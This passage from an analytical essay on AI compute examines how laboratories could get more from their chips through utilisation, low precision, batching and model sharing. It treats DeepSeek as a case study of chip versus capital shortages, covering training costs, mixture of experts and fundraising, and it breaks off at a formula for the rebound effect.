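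A shortage of capital would more likely stop the teacher models from improving than cut off access to them. Followers could then catch up for a while. If they progressed as fast as the leaders did, they would reach today's frontier in about six months by Epoch AI's stricter measure. They would probably take longer, because new teachers accounted for some of their past speed, and the last few months of frontier progress may have needed more compute than they have.

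After that, followers could keep distilling the existing models into smaller and cheaper ones until the students became too small to hold the abilities. Nobody could withdraw the open-weight teachers, so this progress would continue even during a severe shortage of money. But followers would lose ready-made solutions to problems that no model could solve before, and proof that a new ability is possible. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, partly because they knew it could be done.

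The leading laboratories would have the same problem, but they could partly make their own teachers. A laboratory can improve a model with RL, use it to write better examples for the next model, and then run RL on that one, as DeepSeek did on a small scale with R1. This cycle can continue without a larger base model, but each round needs chips for RL, and the gains depend on having tasks that a program or another model can grade reliably. It helps least with the factual knowledge that a larger base model would supply.

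## Getting more from chips already installed

Those rounds of RL would cost less if the laboratory's chips did more useful work per hour. In large training runs, chips usually deliver less than half their advertised speed.

### Why a chip falls short of its peak

Engineers usually work out utilisation from the speed of the whole job:

**utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP needed per token) ÷ peak FLOP per second**

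The small training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) got 558 trillion useful FLOP per second from each H100, or 56% of the chip's peak of 989 trillion. Nobody reaches the full peak, and even an H100 that only multiplies large matrices reaches about 795 trillion, or 80%.

Some of the loss comes from memory, because a chip can't calculate until the numbers reach it. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that a chip that is mostly waiting for data can still look busy on monitoring tools while its utilisation drops. Chips that share a model also wait for each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of exchanging results at 10–15% with 64 chips, and the idle time from splitting a model into four consecutive stages at 15–25%. Scattering a 512-chip job across a congested cluster can make it two to three times slower.

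Big clusters also fail often. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). After a failure, the run has to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since then.

Many chips also sit idle for lack of work. Researchers often run a burst of training, then study the results before deciding what to try next. Customer demand is uneven too. In a day of Microsoft's traffic examined in *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), requests in the busiest second of one five-minute window arrived at 4.2 times the window's average rate. Companies install enough chips for the peaks, which leaves many underused the rest of the time.

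### Published figures

The newest detailed figures for a large run come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes pretraining the model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips in about 22 days. The lowest utilization figure is for Elon Musk's xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia chips. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* attributes that figure to a person who saw an internal memo. Digital Citizen's *xAI reportedly uses only a small part of its huge NVIDIA GPU fleet* gives figures for Google and Meta, but the evidence behind them is weaker.

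| Training run or company | Utilisation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small runs on H100s, 2025 | 56% | *Deep Ignorance* |
| Google | About 46% | Digital Citizen |
| Meta | About 43% | Digital Citizen |
| Beam, pretraining, running steadily | 21% | Reflection AI |
| Beam, pretraining, including restarts | 18% | Reflection AI |
| Beam, further training before RL | 13.7% | Reflection AI |
| xAI | About 11% | The Information |

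Beam loses about a seventh of its steady output to restarts. It also uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token, so its chips constantly pass data to whichever chip holds the right parameters. This probably explains some of the gap with Google and Meta.

Serving figures are harder to compare because they usually measure how active the chips are rather than how much useful calculation they do. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests to a small model on eight chips and found that chip activity averaged 18.9%.

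### Serving more tokens with the same chip

Storing numbers in fewer bits lets a chip process more of them at once and move less data. Most training has used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's newest chips have circuits for 4-bit ones. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so small groups of numbers share a scale that sets the range they can cover. If the largest number in a group is 10, a scale of 16 covers it, while a scale of 8 makes the steps between values half as wide but stores the 10 as 8.

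*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) measured this trade-off between speed and accuracy on a model with 8 billion parameters. Training ran at 18,800 tokens per second per chip in 16-bit numbers, 27,600 with Nvidia's 4-bit software and up to 37,900 with Hu's own. The model trained with Nvidia's software finished with an error 1.34% higher than the 16-bit model's. If error falls with compute as it did in the small transformers that Gundlach and colleagues measured, making up that difference would take at least 15% more compute, which would reduce the gain from 47% to about 27%. Keeping the last four blocks of the model in 16-bit numbers cut the extra error to 0.87% and barely slowed training. Hu's methods ranked differently on later tests of ability than on training error, so a laboratory would want to run its own checks before using them for a frontier run.

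When a chip serves a model, reading memory is usually the bottleneck. The chip has to read the model's active parameters to generate a token, but one read can serve a whole batch of users. Suppose reading takes 10 milliseconds and the calculation takes 0.1 milliseconds per user. With one user, the chip generates 99 tokens a second and spends 1% of its time calculating. With 100 users, each pass takes 20 milliseconds, so the chip generates 5,000 tokens a second and spends half its time calculating. Each user now gets 50 tokens a second instead of 99, so the operator has to decide how slow an answer customers will accept.

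Speculative decoding also uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the chip waits for memory. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. Reflection AI's drafting model proposes seven tokens at a time. On programming work, Beam advanced by an average of 4.8 tokens per pass instead of one. Across five tests, generation speed rose 2.0- to 3.0-fold for a single request and 1.9- to 2.8-fold with 32 requests at once. The gain shrinks as the batch grows because larger batches leave less idle capacity for checking drafts. Multiplying the gains from batching and drafting would therefore overstate their combined effect.

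Reading a prompt and writing an answer also suit different machines. A chip reads a whole prompt in one large calculation but writes the answer a token at a time, mostly waiting for memory. If one chip does both, a long prompt delays everyone else's answers, so many operators use separate groups of chips for the two jobs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes doing this with DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s, while also spreading the model's parameters more widely so that each chip could handle larger batches. Together, these changes raised output up to fivefold over a simpler way of splitting the model across the same chips. This was the state of the art in open software in May 2025. Separating the two jobs depends on fast links, because the reading chips must send their intermediate results to the writing chips. Many ordinary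 clusters lack such links, according to *Efficient LLM Serving on Commodity GPU Clusters with Data-Reduced Cross-Instance Orchestration* by Du, Zhang and colleagues.

These methods also help RL. In Reflection AI's four-week RL run on about 10,500 chips, 3.9 to 5.4 chips generated attempts for every chip that updated the model, so roughly four-fifths of the chips were doing the same kind of work as serving.

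### Filling idle chips

A company that offers many models normally reserves chips for each of them, even those hardly anybody uses. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Aegaeon* that 94% of the 779 models on Alibaba's model marketplace received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 chips. Sharing is difficult because a chip's memory holds only two or three typical models. Software can load models as requests arrive, but it usually switches only after finishing an answer, which takes about 17 seconds. If 100 models each get a request about every 27 seconds, about 46 are busy at any moment, so the company still needs about 46 sets of chips.

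Aegaeon, which Alibaba built with Peking University, switches models between tokens instead. It can pause one model partway through an answer, load another in under a second and return to the first before the user notices a delay. In tests, one chip served up to seven models. In Alibaba's service, 213 chips did the work of 1,192 in serving 47 models, and chip utilization rose from 13–34% to 48%. If Alibaba cut chip use by the same 82% for every rarely used model, it would free about 14% of the 30,000 chips. A laboratory that serves a few popular models would gain much less. Aegaeon's advantage over simpler sharing methods also disappeared when Xiang and colleagues required very fast responses.

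Chips left idle during quiet hours are another source of computing capacity. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that in the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 models on 278 servers at the peak and about 227 on average, each with eight chips. At night it moved servers to research and training. The difference between peak and average use was about 9,800 chip-hours a day, so ten days of spare capacity would match the 100,000 chip-hours of RL that produced R1-Zero. DeepSeek also tried to attract more customers at night by cutting prices by 50–75% between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Announces Nighttime API Call Price Reduction, with Discounts Up to 75%*.

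Shorter lulls are harder to use because reloading a model takes tens of seconds, while demand can jump in one or two seconds. Gao and colleagues keep the serving model and the RL model in the same chips' memory. Customers' requests go first, and RL attempts, which can wait a few seconds, use the remaining capacity. RL ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as it did on its own fixed group of chips, and customers' response times stayed within their limits. The tests used at most 64 serving chips and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method works on frontier models.

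### One model on the same chips for six weeks

DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows how much software alone can do. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured how fast several kinds of chip ran the model from its release in April 2026 and repeated the tests as engineers improved the serving programs. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report these gains:

| Chip | Change in throughput | Period |
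|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | About 1.7× | 43 days |
| Nvidia B300 | 3× | Under a week |
| AMD MI355X | Over 100× | About a month |

The B200 figure is the most useful for a laboratory that has run its chips for a while. With the speed for each user held at 50 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis found that output per megawatt of data-centre power rose from 300,000 tokens a second to nearly 500,000. Each B200 takes about 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of the building's power, so output per chip rose from about 650 tokens a second to almost 1,100. The improvement came from better 4-bit calculation, spreading the model over more chips and smarter scheduling.

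AMD's hundredfold gain reflects mainly how slow its chip was at the start. On release day the chip generated one or two tokens a second for each user, well below reading speed, because many calculations ran through slow general-purpose code. Engineers spent the next month replacing that code, which made an unusable system competitive. A system that already worked well could not improve by as much.

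Even a 1.7-fold gain every 43 days would compound to about ninetyfold in a year, which is impossible on a fixed chip. SemiAnalysis measured the period of fastest improvement, just after a new model design had begun running on software written for older models. A laboratory can write its serving software before it releases a model, so it may already have much of this gain on the first day.

### A gain that comes once

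Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and raises their utilisation from 35% to 50%. Its compute rises by a factor of 0.50 ÷ 0.35, or 1.43. To get the same increase by buying chips, it would need about 4,300 more, which would cost $86 million at $20,000 each, before buildings and power. That is a substantial saving for a company that can't borrow.

Another 1.43-fold gain would be harder because it would require 71% utilisation, and one more would be impossible because it would require 102%. If an H100's practical limit is about 80%, a laboratory starting at 35% can gain at most a factor of 2.3.

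Software can keep improving because there may always be a better method to find. At the older estimate of threefold a year, software progress matches the 1.43-fold gain from better utilisation in about four months, and even raising utilisation from 35% to 100% would be worth less than a year of software progress. Better utilisation would postpone a compute shortage, and the chips would keep doing the extra work every year, but the amount of work would stop growing once utilisation stopped rising.

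Low-precision arithmetic seems to be an exception because it raises the chip's peak. Hu's 4-bit training reached 86% of the chip's 16-bit peak, while the 16-bit version reached about 44%. But a developer who has gone from 16 bits to 4 has few bits left to remove. Some optimisation work must also be redone for each new chip or model design, as the V4 results show. Redoing it adds nothing to a laboratory's compute if it only returns utilisation to its old level.

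### Moving chips from customers to research

A laboratory can also give its researchers more compute by serving fewer customers. This costs very little overnight, but during busy hours it costs revenue. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that serving cost DeepSeek $87,072 a day at a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and that daily revenue would have been $562,027 if every token had sold at R1's price. That is almost $13 per chip-hour, so moving a chip-hour to research would have given up as much as six times its rent in revenue. Actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper, the website and app were free, and night prices were discounted.

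Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show a similar ratio, nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of compute spent on paying customers. If Anthropic moved a tenth of that compute to research, its research and training budget would rise by about 4%. Revenue would fall by $1.6 billion if it dropped in proportion. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since Anthropic could turn away its least profitable customers first or tighten limits on subscriptions. But demand already exceeds its capacity, so it would have to refuse some customers.

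A shortage of money pushes a laboratory to sell compute it would otherwise use for research. Selling 4% of its compute this way could bring in far more cash than the compute costs, as long as customers keep buying. The laboratory might then do less research even if it kept all its chips.

### Keeping older chips in service

Chips are also worth more if they stay useful longer, but there is little evidence of how long they do. The lenders financing Anthropic's TPU racks expect five years of lease payments, which doesn't establish how long the racks will remain useful.

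Older chips are easier to use fully for inference than for training. In a large training run, chips work in step, and the slower ones can delay the rest. Inference requests don't need to finish together, so an operator can send easier ones to older chips. Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, contains more than 220,000 chips of several types. Tom's Hardware reports that this mixture made it unsuitable for training xAI's Grok models, and that Anthropic now uses it for inference. The cluster may also have had more capacity than Grok's users needed, so the age of its chips may not be the only reason for the change.

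Software can make a mixed collection of chips more useful. The system described in *Coral* (2026), which assigns several models to different types of rented chips, cut serving costs by up to 2.8-fold compared with the best alternative. Xiang and colleagues also ran Aegaeon on four A10s, an older and smaller Nvidia chip, and still shared them among several models of 6 or 7 billion parameters. Older chips are less suited to larger models. The H200, a generation older than the B200, could run V4 Pro on release day but not in the model's native 4-bit format, so its owners missed some of the savings from low precision. An old chip also takes up power and space that a newer one could use better, though this matters less to a laboratory that can't afford the newer chip.

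### What the largest laboratories have left

The leading laboratories may have taken most of these gains already. They employ many of the best engineers and spend enormous sums on chips, so they have had a strong reason to look for waste. A researcher at one of xAI's rivals told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get past 40% utilization, which fits the reported figures for Google and Meta. By early 2025 DeepSeek was already training in 8-bit numbers and moving servers to research at night. Anthropic's shared pool of chips lets it fill many quiet hours without any new system. If a laboratory at 45% can realistically reach 60%, it will gain a third more compute.

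There are also signs that utilisation could rise considerably. xAI, one of the world's largest chip buyers, would get almost four times as much work from the same chips if it could go from 11% to Meta's reported 43%. Other laboratories presumably do better than xAI, since The Information's source called 11% "appallingly low", but Reflection AI, a well-funded newcomer, is also far behind the leaders at 18%. RL may also have room to improve, because Denain and Wu put its utilisation well below that of pretraining and laboratories have had less time to work on it.

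Companies that use their chips badly therefore seem to have the most to gain. The leaders can probably expect gains of a few tens of per cent in pretraining, and perhaps more in RL and research experiments. Outsiders can't check this directly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their utilisation. A useful clue would be a laboratory that stopped buying chips but kept producing more tokens, without making customers wait longer or doing less research.

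## DeepSeek as the test case

DeepSeek publishes more than most laboratories about its chips, methods and training-run costs. It has had far less compute than the American leaders, partly because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Its models are therefore the closest thing to a natural experiment on scarce compute. But DeepSeek also had much less money than its rivals, so it is hard to tell which shortage mattered.

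### What the $5.6 million covers

The well-known figure for V3, which came out in December 2024, is from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It adds up the chip-hours of three stages and multiplies them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
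| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek pretrained on 2,048 of them for just under two months. The headline figure is based on hypothetical rent. Buying that many chips at $20,000 each would have cost about $41 million up front, more than seven times as much.

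DeepSeek states that the total leaves out its earlier research and its experiments on designs, algorithms and data. If the final run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, V3 cost something like $25–58 million in compute to develop. This is a rough guess, since those shares describe companies' spending as a whole rather than spending on one model. The total also leaves out the cost of making the model from DeepSeek's own R1 series that it used to teach V3 to reason in post-training.

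The American agencies objected to a different omission, the cost of distilled data, but that cost was probably small. To add a tenth to V3's total, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 22 billion tokens at $25 per million, slightly more than the number of tokens in all the worked examples used to train the open model Olmo 3. The data could still have been worth much more to DeepSeek than it cost.

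Training R1 on top of V3 added little to the cost. At the same rent of $2 per chip-hour, the 100,000 chip-hours of RL for R1-Zero would cost $200,000. In the published version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek reports a total of $294,000 for R1's training beyond V3.

The company's stock of chips cost far more than any of these runs. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, guessed in late 2024 that DeepSeek had upwards of 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that it had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, according to Swissinfo's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha*. The two figures may not be comparable, because some Hopper chips are much weaker than others. At $20,000 each, the chips would have cost between $400 million and $1 billion, excluding buildings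 and power. Renting 20,000 of them would cost about $350 million a year, and V3's final run would occupy them for only six days.

### Running only part of the model

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. V4-Pro, from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion. Both use mixture of experts, which splits the largest part of each layer into many small networks called experts. In V4-Pro, a layer has 384 experts to choose from and one more that processes every token. For each token, the layer does the following:

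1. It compares the token's current representation, a list of numbers, with a stored list for each expert. This gives every expert a score.
2. It runs the six experts with the highest scores, along with the one that every token uses.
3. It adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

The model stores what it has learned across 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Using all of them would take 18 times as much compute. The real saving is smaller, because an ordinary model of the same quality would need fewer than 671 billion parameters. Published estimates of the saving range from 2-fold to 20-fold.

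The chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory and pass tokens to one another, which is especially difficult on H800s because their links are slow. DeepSeek rewrote its training program so that the chips calculate while the data is travelling. It also had to spread work evenly across the experts. If most tokens go to the same few experts, some chips have too much work while others wait. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score, lowering the adjustment after any step in which the expert had too much work and raising it when the expert had too little. The adjustment affects which experts run but not how much weight their outputs get.

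DeepSeek had already tested this design in V2, the previous model. V3 also used 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic, which DeepSeek claims nobody had shown to work in such a large model.

### Reading long texts for less

A transformer uses attention to relate each new token to the earlier ones. It stores a set of numbers for each earlier token in a memory cache. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the total number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the length. An agent that works for hours and rereads its own records can easily spend most of its compute on attention.

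V3 compresses the numbers for each token into a shorter list, stores only that list, and reconstructs the numbers from it when needed. This saves memory, but the model still has to compute attention over every earlier token for each new one.

V4 merges tokens as well. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of layer, which alternate through most of the model. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro handles them like this:

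- In the lighter kind, every four tokens become one entry, leaving 250,000 entries. A quick scoring step in low-precision numbers picks the 1,024 most relevant, and the full calculation uses only those. Looking at a selection in this way is called sparse attention.
- In the heavier kind, every 128 tokens become one entry, leaving about 7,800, and the layer uses all of them.

Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

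For a text of this length, DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOP per new token and 10% of its cache, although V4-Pro has more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% of the FLOP and 7% of the cache. The saving is largest for very long texts and much smaller for short questions, so it mainly makes long agent tasks cheaper to serve and lets the same chips handle more of them.

### Training compute next to American models

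The rule that training compute is roughly six times model size times data also works for mixture of experts, if only the active parameters count:

**FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash, April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
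| V4-Pro, April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The V3 figure can be checked against its chip-hours. At an H800's 16-bit peak, 2,664,000 hours would give 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule implies a utilisation of about 35%, the top of the range Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. At the same rent and utilisation, V4-Pro's pretraining would cost about $16 million.

According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times V3's total, and did no better. At 35% utilisation, that comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper concludes that better algorithms could keep raising capability even if growth in compute suddenly stopped. But the comparison favours V3, because Llama runs all its parameters for every token, and the critic of Scher's catch-up estimate cited it as a model whose developer had made up for inefficient methods with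 compute.

Other American models used even more compute. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). V4-Pro's pretraining used about half as much as GPT-4 and a fiftieth as much as Grok 4. RL seems to have taken about half of Grok 4's compute, so a fairer comparison is that V4-Pro's pretraining used about a twenty-fifth as much as Grok 4's.

The rule leaves out RL, synthetic data generation, failed runs and all the experiments before the final run. It ignores the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, and it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. It also misses some overhead, such as DeepSeek's fix for the instability that V4's training showed at times, which made each step about 20% slower while it was active. American laboratories rarely publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders usually estimate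 compute from chips and training time, and an error of a factor of two would not be surprising.

DeepSeek's pretraining compute roughly tripled in the sixteen months from V3 to V4-Pro, which is a little more than doubling each year.

V4-Flash is the better test of what its methods achieved alone, because it took about a quarter less compute than V3. In DeepSeek's internal tests, its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks but did worse on the maths problems. If V3.2's base took about as much compute as V3's, the compute saving was at least 1.3-fold in sixteen months, and it must be larger at equal ability because V4-Flash was somewhat better. The usual estimate of threefold a year would give more than fourfold. V4-Flash also has less than half as many parameters in total and handles much longer texts. Still, the comparison suggests that much of DeepSeek's recent progress came from post-training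 rather than from more efficient pretraining.

### How many months behind

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best models on reasoning tests, where it scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at its highest thinking setting. It trailed Gemini by more on factual knowledge. On DeepSeek's internal agent test, it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier.

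Independent scores are less favorable to DeepSeek. By the summer of 2026, V4-Pro was 13 points behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, so DeepSeek trailed another Chinese start-up as well as the American labs.

Liang gave investors a longer estimate of the lag. According to Swissinfo, he said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, had got comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute, and hoped to cut the lag to three to six months. He may have had chips in mind as much as models, because iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese digest of the same meeting, lists the 12-to-18-month figure under computing power.

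What DeepSeek proves depends heavily on which lag is right. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, a company with a twentieth of the leaders' compute and merely average methods would need about sixteen months to match what they can do today. A lag of 12 to 18 months is therefore what one would expect from an ordinary follower. If the lag is only three to six months, general progress accounts for a factor of about 2 to 3. The remaining factor of 6 to 11 could come from better methods, distillation, more inference on each benchmark question, or tuning to the benchmarks. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the twentieth seems to describe whole companies rather than single training runs.

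### DeepSeek starts raising money

For most of its life, DeepSeek took no outside investment and lived on the profits of High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. In April 2026 it was reported to be seeking at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. By the end of May, it had raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. The amount raised was roughly 1,300 times the headline cost of V3.

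Liang put in about $3 billion himself. He kept control by requiring most outside investors to invest through a partnership that he manages, and they can't sell for five years, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The state's AI fund invested about $150 million directly, much less than it had first planned. DeepSeek intends to spend the money on research and more computing infrastructure. The sum is modest by American standards. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in the same month as DeepSeek, according to Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*.

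DeepSeek seems to want more capital. Dir.bg's *Китай изостава в надпреварата за изкуствен интелект* reports second-hand that by November the company was preparing to list on the Shanghai stock exchange.

### What Liang told investors

Most of Liang's recent statements come from one online meeting with investors that lasted about four hours. The best source is the Chinese business outlet Yicai, whose reporter had seen minutes of the meeting. His remark about the gap in resources comes from those minutes, as reported in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Reuters relied on Yicai. A purported full transcript began to circulate online in July 2026, and the more detailed figures in the press come from that leak, which DeepSeek has not confirmed.

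In the leaked text, Liang puts the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters. He says training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, according to Xataka's *Cuatro chips de Huawei por uno de Nvidia*. No American laboratory has published such a parameter count, so 800 billion is his guess. His GB300 figure is at least consistent with it. By the rule above, training a model of that size on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 48 times as much as V3 took. If a GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, 50,000 of them would finish in around six weeks at V3's utilisation.

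DeepSeek's 20,000 H-series equivalents would need about nine months, during which the company would have to stop its research and turn away its customers. That lends some support to the remark that "we simply can't afford to train the largest models", which Stan (2026) attributes to Liang in *China's AI financing gap*. It isn't clear that "afford" refers to money. *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (TechNews, 2026) summarizes him as saying that DeepSeek's compute supports models of around ten billion parameters and that larger ones would need far more resources than it can currently obtain. The ten billion can't be an exact figure, since V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, though V4-Flash has 13 billion.

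### Chips or money

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes Liang saying in 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and blaming the American ban on advanced chips. Much of what he told investors two years later fits that. He said that DeepSeek buys as many chips as it can at a reasonable price, because buying Nvidia chips is better than leaving the money in the bank. In GameStar's *Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab*, he says that it would hardly matter if Huawei's system cost 50%, 100% or even 200% more than Nvidia's. A company that was mainly short of money would care about paying three times as much. He said the problem was Huawei's limited production. Huawei was providing DeepSeek with capacity equal to about 16,000 accelerators. He counts four of these as one GB300, so that is worth about 4,000 GB300s, or 8% of what he thinks a leading model needs.

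An analyst at the consultancy Ankura similarly told Reuters, according to Outlook Business, that DeepSeek has no reason to match American budgets because it can't buy the best American hardware. Money also seems to have been plentiful in China. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes state-led funding that reached AI companies faster than the industry could absorb it.

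The research firm Rhodium Group makes the opposing case in *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), arguing that a shortage of money, as well as of chips, holds back Chinese spending. It studied the finances of 13 listed Chinese companies, from cloud providers and telecoms operators to two AI laboratories, and expects them to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure this year, against about $800 billion of investment in American data centres. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies depend on bank loans and share sales, and haven't turned to the bond market as the Americans have. Rhodium puts the yearly revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion, of which DeepSeek earns roughly $500 million, according to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见*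 (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times the Chinese total.

Other figures also show that capital is much scarcer in China. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025 and $285.9 billion into American AI, according to Stan. In the first quarter of 2026, Chinese AI start-ups raised $16.2 billion while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, which uses two data sets that aren't strictly comparable. The rating agency Moody's finds that American cloud providers can raise money on much better terms, according to Caixin Global (2026).

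Low investment doesn't by itself show that money was the limit, because investors have little reason to pay for data centres that nobody can fill with chips. Rhodium's own account supports this. Tencent's spending fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. In 2026, as domestic production rose and Nvidia's H200 seemed to become easier to buy, the 13 companies' planned spending doubled. So the companies found the money when chips became available, even with negative cash flow.

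Chip restrictions may well have mattered more than money up to 2025, but money may well have become more important each year since. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told The New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run, according to Stan. China's STAR 50 index of technology shares has fallen 43% since late July, which makes it harder to raise money by selling shares. Rhodium also expects the state to direct its support to chip production rather than the laboratories.

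The two shortages also make each other worse. If a company needs four Huawei chips to replace one from Nvidia, and the whole system costs more, an export ban reduces the computation each dollar buys. DeepSeek then needs more capital than an American laboratory for the same training run.

By mid-2026, DeepSeek seems to have been limited more by chips than by capital. At Nvidia rents of $2 an hour and V3's utilisation, the training run for an 800-billion-parameter model would cost about $260 million. If that run used between 9.6% and 22.6% of the R&D compute, the whole programme would cost $1.1–2.7 billion. The $7.4 billion could cover that once, or perhaps several times, if DeepSeek could get the chips. Before the funding round, DeepSeek had about $500 million of yearly revenue and whatever High-Flyer could spare, so it would have struggled to fund the programme even without export controls.

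### What the case shows for each view

The catch-up view fits DeepSeek's record best. V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly six or seven months after they came out, and V4-Pro was again behind the best American models. No DeepSeek model has advanced the frontier in every area. But a strong version of the view, that followers spend less mainly because they copy a teacher model, leaves out a lot. DeepSeek's form of mixture of experts, compressed attention and 8-bit training all save compute without a teacher, and leading laboratories can use them too.

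What DeepSeek did after its success supports the dependence view. It tripled its pretraining compute, raised billions of dollars, and named compute as its main constraint. Its larger V4 model also contained far more factual knowledge than the smaller one, a gap that more efficient training of the smaller model had not closed. Liang had a reason to stress his need for chips when he was asking investors for money to buy them, but he had complained about chips since at least 2024, when he wasn't raising money.

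DeepSeek's research is harder to reconcile with the dependence view, because the company found several of the most useful methods of the past few years with perhaps a twentieth of its rivals' compute. According to iFeng, Liang told investors that research into step-by-step reasoning needs only a few chips, and that the company is limited by a lack of ideas. Barnett similarly found that many published innovations took little compute to discover. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much compute it used on ideas that failed.

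DeepSeek supports the substitution view by showing that a laboratory can achieve a lot on a small budget when it designs its model around the chips it has. A Western laboratory that lost its funding could immediately copy much of this, because DeepSeek has published its methods. The case doesn't show how fast the best models would improve if the leaders' compute stopped growing, because American laboratories were spending more and releasing stronger models throughout these years, and DeepSeek could learn from their results. A worldwide shortage of capital would slow the American laboratories too. Unlike an export ban, it would leave chips on the market, probably at lower prices, for any laboratory that still had cash.

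## Whether efficiency lowers spending or raises it

DeepSeek followed its cheap V3 model with a larger one and then raised billions of dollars to buy more chips. Another company could have used the same methods to do the same work as before for less money. If most companies do that, efficiency will reduce the need for capital, and data-centre owners could end up with chips that nobody rents.

### The rebound effect

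In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. Economists call this extra use a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox if it is large enough to cancel the saving.

The outcome depends on how strongly customers respond to price, which economists measure with the price elasticity of demand, written ε here:

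**new use ÷ old use = (old price ÷ new price)^ε**

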